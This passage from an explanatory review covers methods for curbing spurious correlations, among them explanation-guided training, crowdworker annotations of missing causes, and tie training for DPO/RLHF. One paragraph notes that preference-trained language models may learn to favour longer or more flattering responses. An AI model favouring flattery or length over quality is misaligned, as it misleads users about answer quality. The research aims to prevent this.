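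The method should do better with signals that people can't perceive. A description that mentions a faint checkerboard would score badly because nobody could use it to label an X-ray by eye. But a description of a real sign of disease that is too faint to see would also score badly, unless people had instruments to detect it.

All of this is still theoretical. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that she and her colleagues had no version that seemed likely to work, although some completely impractical ones would do roughly the right thing. The 2022 review doesn't report any experiments with the method. But researchers have tested more modest ways of giving a model human knowledge about what matters, mostly with small models and artificial tasks.

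### Showing the model the reason for a label

A label says that a photograph shows a husky but not why. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, add the reason by highlighting a region of the picture that is enough to determine the label. Earlier methods usually added a penalty to the training loss:

label loss + λ × (difference between the model's pixel map and the region people marked)

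Tao and Shokri give two reasons why this often fails. Pixel maps are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, and the two parts of the loss can push the model in opposite directions.

The method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second hides everything outside the highlighted region and records the network's internal response to what remains. A small extra layer then learns to make the network's response to the full picture resemble that recorded response, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

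They tested networks with two or three convolutional layers on drawings of triangles, simple drawings of foxes and cats, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The foxes had triangular heads and the cats had round ones. After training on 100 drawings, half of each animal, the networks had to tell triangles from circles drawn without bodies. Networks trained on labels alone averaged 62.3 per cent, those trained with an earlier penalty method 60.6 per cent, and those trained with the new method 81.3 per cent. With 1,000 drawings, of which only a tenth belonged to one class, the new method had no advantage.

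The researchers also added coloured or plain squares whose colour or position indicated the class. Networks trained with reasons did best on clean test pictures in all three datasets. But Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons.

Highlighting is also of little use when the spurious signal is inside the region that matters. In the pneumonia study, most parts of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network that used only the lungs might still identify it. Highlighting adds to the cost of labelling, too. Tao and Shokri quote prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around part of a picture. If a reason costs as much as a box, a picture with a label and a reason costs four times as much as one with only a label. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many pictures to reach the same accuracy, so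 it would save money wherever it needed less than a quarter as many.

### Asking people what the data leave out

People can also suggest causes that the dataset doesn't record. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns that obesity predicts heart disease and then does badly on smokers, who tend to be thinner but are at high risk. Someone who sees a thin patient with heart disease might guess that the patient smokes.

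Srivastava and colleagues showed crowdworkers training examples with their labels and asked them to explain, in their own words, what might have led to each label. A program converted the answers into numbers so that similar answers were close together. The researchers trained a model to do well even on the group where it performed worst, among all sufficiently large groups of examples with similar features and answers. This resembles Group DRO, but nobody has to define the groups in advance. The method assumes that the label depends on the features and the factor missing from the data in the same way in training and testing. The model doesn't need the crowdworkers' answers once it is in use.

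One experiment used 4,000 handwritten digits, about a tenth of them rotated and another tenth partly hidden. All the test digits were upside down. Ordinary training scored 43 per cent, the new method 48 per cent, and the same method with the true transformations 52 per cent. Shuffling the crowdworkers' answers among the digits lowered accuracy to 42 per cent, so the gain came from the content of those answers. But the crowdworkers had a strong hint, because they were asked what transformation had happened to the image.

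In the other, more realistic experiment, the model predicted whether a police stop in New York had led to an arrest. Four-fifths of the training stops were in Manhattan, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn. The crowdworkers' answers raised accuracy from 60.5 to 62 per cent.

The answers also raised the accuracy of predicting where a stop had happened from 61.3 to 64.8 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that people had picked up information about the missing factor. However, the crowdworkers knew whether each stop had led to an arrest, and adding that fact to the original features gave 65.9 per cent. The answers might therefore have helped to predict location partly by revealing the label. Both experiments used logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about large networks.

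### Telling the model that two answers are equally good

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people prefer. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the preferred responses tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to favour length or flattery.

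Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO mathematically. In the simplest version of their equations, responses differ only in quality and length. Let μ_q and μ_l be the preferred response's average lead in each, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences, with both differences scaled to have a mean square of 1. The weight that the model gives to length is then proportional to

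(μ_l − ρμ_q) / (1 − ρ²)

The number of pairs doesn't appear in this formula, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight. The weight is zero only if the lead in length is exactly what length's correlation with quality would imply.

Their solution, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in other ways, and labels the winner at random. Let m be how strongly the model favours one response in such a pair. The average loss over the two possible labels is

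½ ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ ln(1 + eᵐ)

which is smallest when m is 0. The responses are equally good, so the model can reach 0 only by ignoring the irrelevant differences. If a share t of all pairs are ties, and they differ in length as much as the other pairs do, the denominator in the earlier formula becomes 1 − ρ² + t/(1 − t). With ρ = 0.9 and a quarter of the pairs tied, the weight on length falls by about 64 per cent.

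People don't have to name the irrelevant feature, as long as some of the tied responses happen to differ in it. For huskies, the equivalent would be two photographs of the same dog, one on snow and one on grass, labelled as equally husky-like.

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describe a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. In two of the three conditions, the researchers added 30 per cent ties to the full set of ordinary pairs:

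| Training data | Correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with small irrelevant differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with large irrelevant differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Tie training therefore helped a lot when the correlation no longer held and did almost no harm when it did. In a separate test with a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25 per cent when the correlations were reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 per cent at 32,000 pairs.

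The researchers knew which hotels were equally good because they had written the rule, but with real responses, somebody has to judge. A reader of the post objected that a judge might rely on how good a response looks, and Thornley and colleagues agreed that tie training can't go beyond the best judgement available. A biased judge could even do harm. For example, someone who overrates length would call a long, mediocre answer and a short, good one equal, and training on that tie would teach the model to overrate length too.

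Ties are more effective when they are chosen carefully. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues picked the ties on which an already trained model most strongly favoured one response. With 500 ties and the correlations reversed, accuracy on a version of the hotel task was 92.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for randomly chosen ties. On a task where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, accuracy was 68.4 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent. Both tests again used the small Llama model, and the researchers created the ties by changing details they already knew were irrelevant. They leave open how to make reliable ties from ordinary preference data, where nobody has a list of those details.
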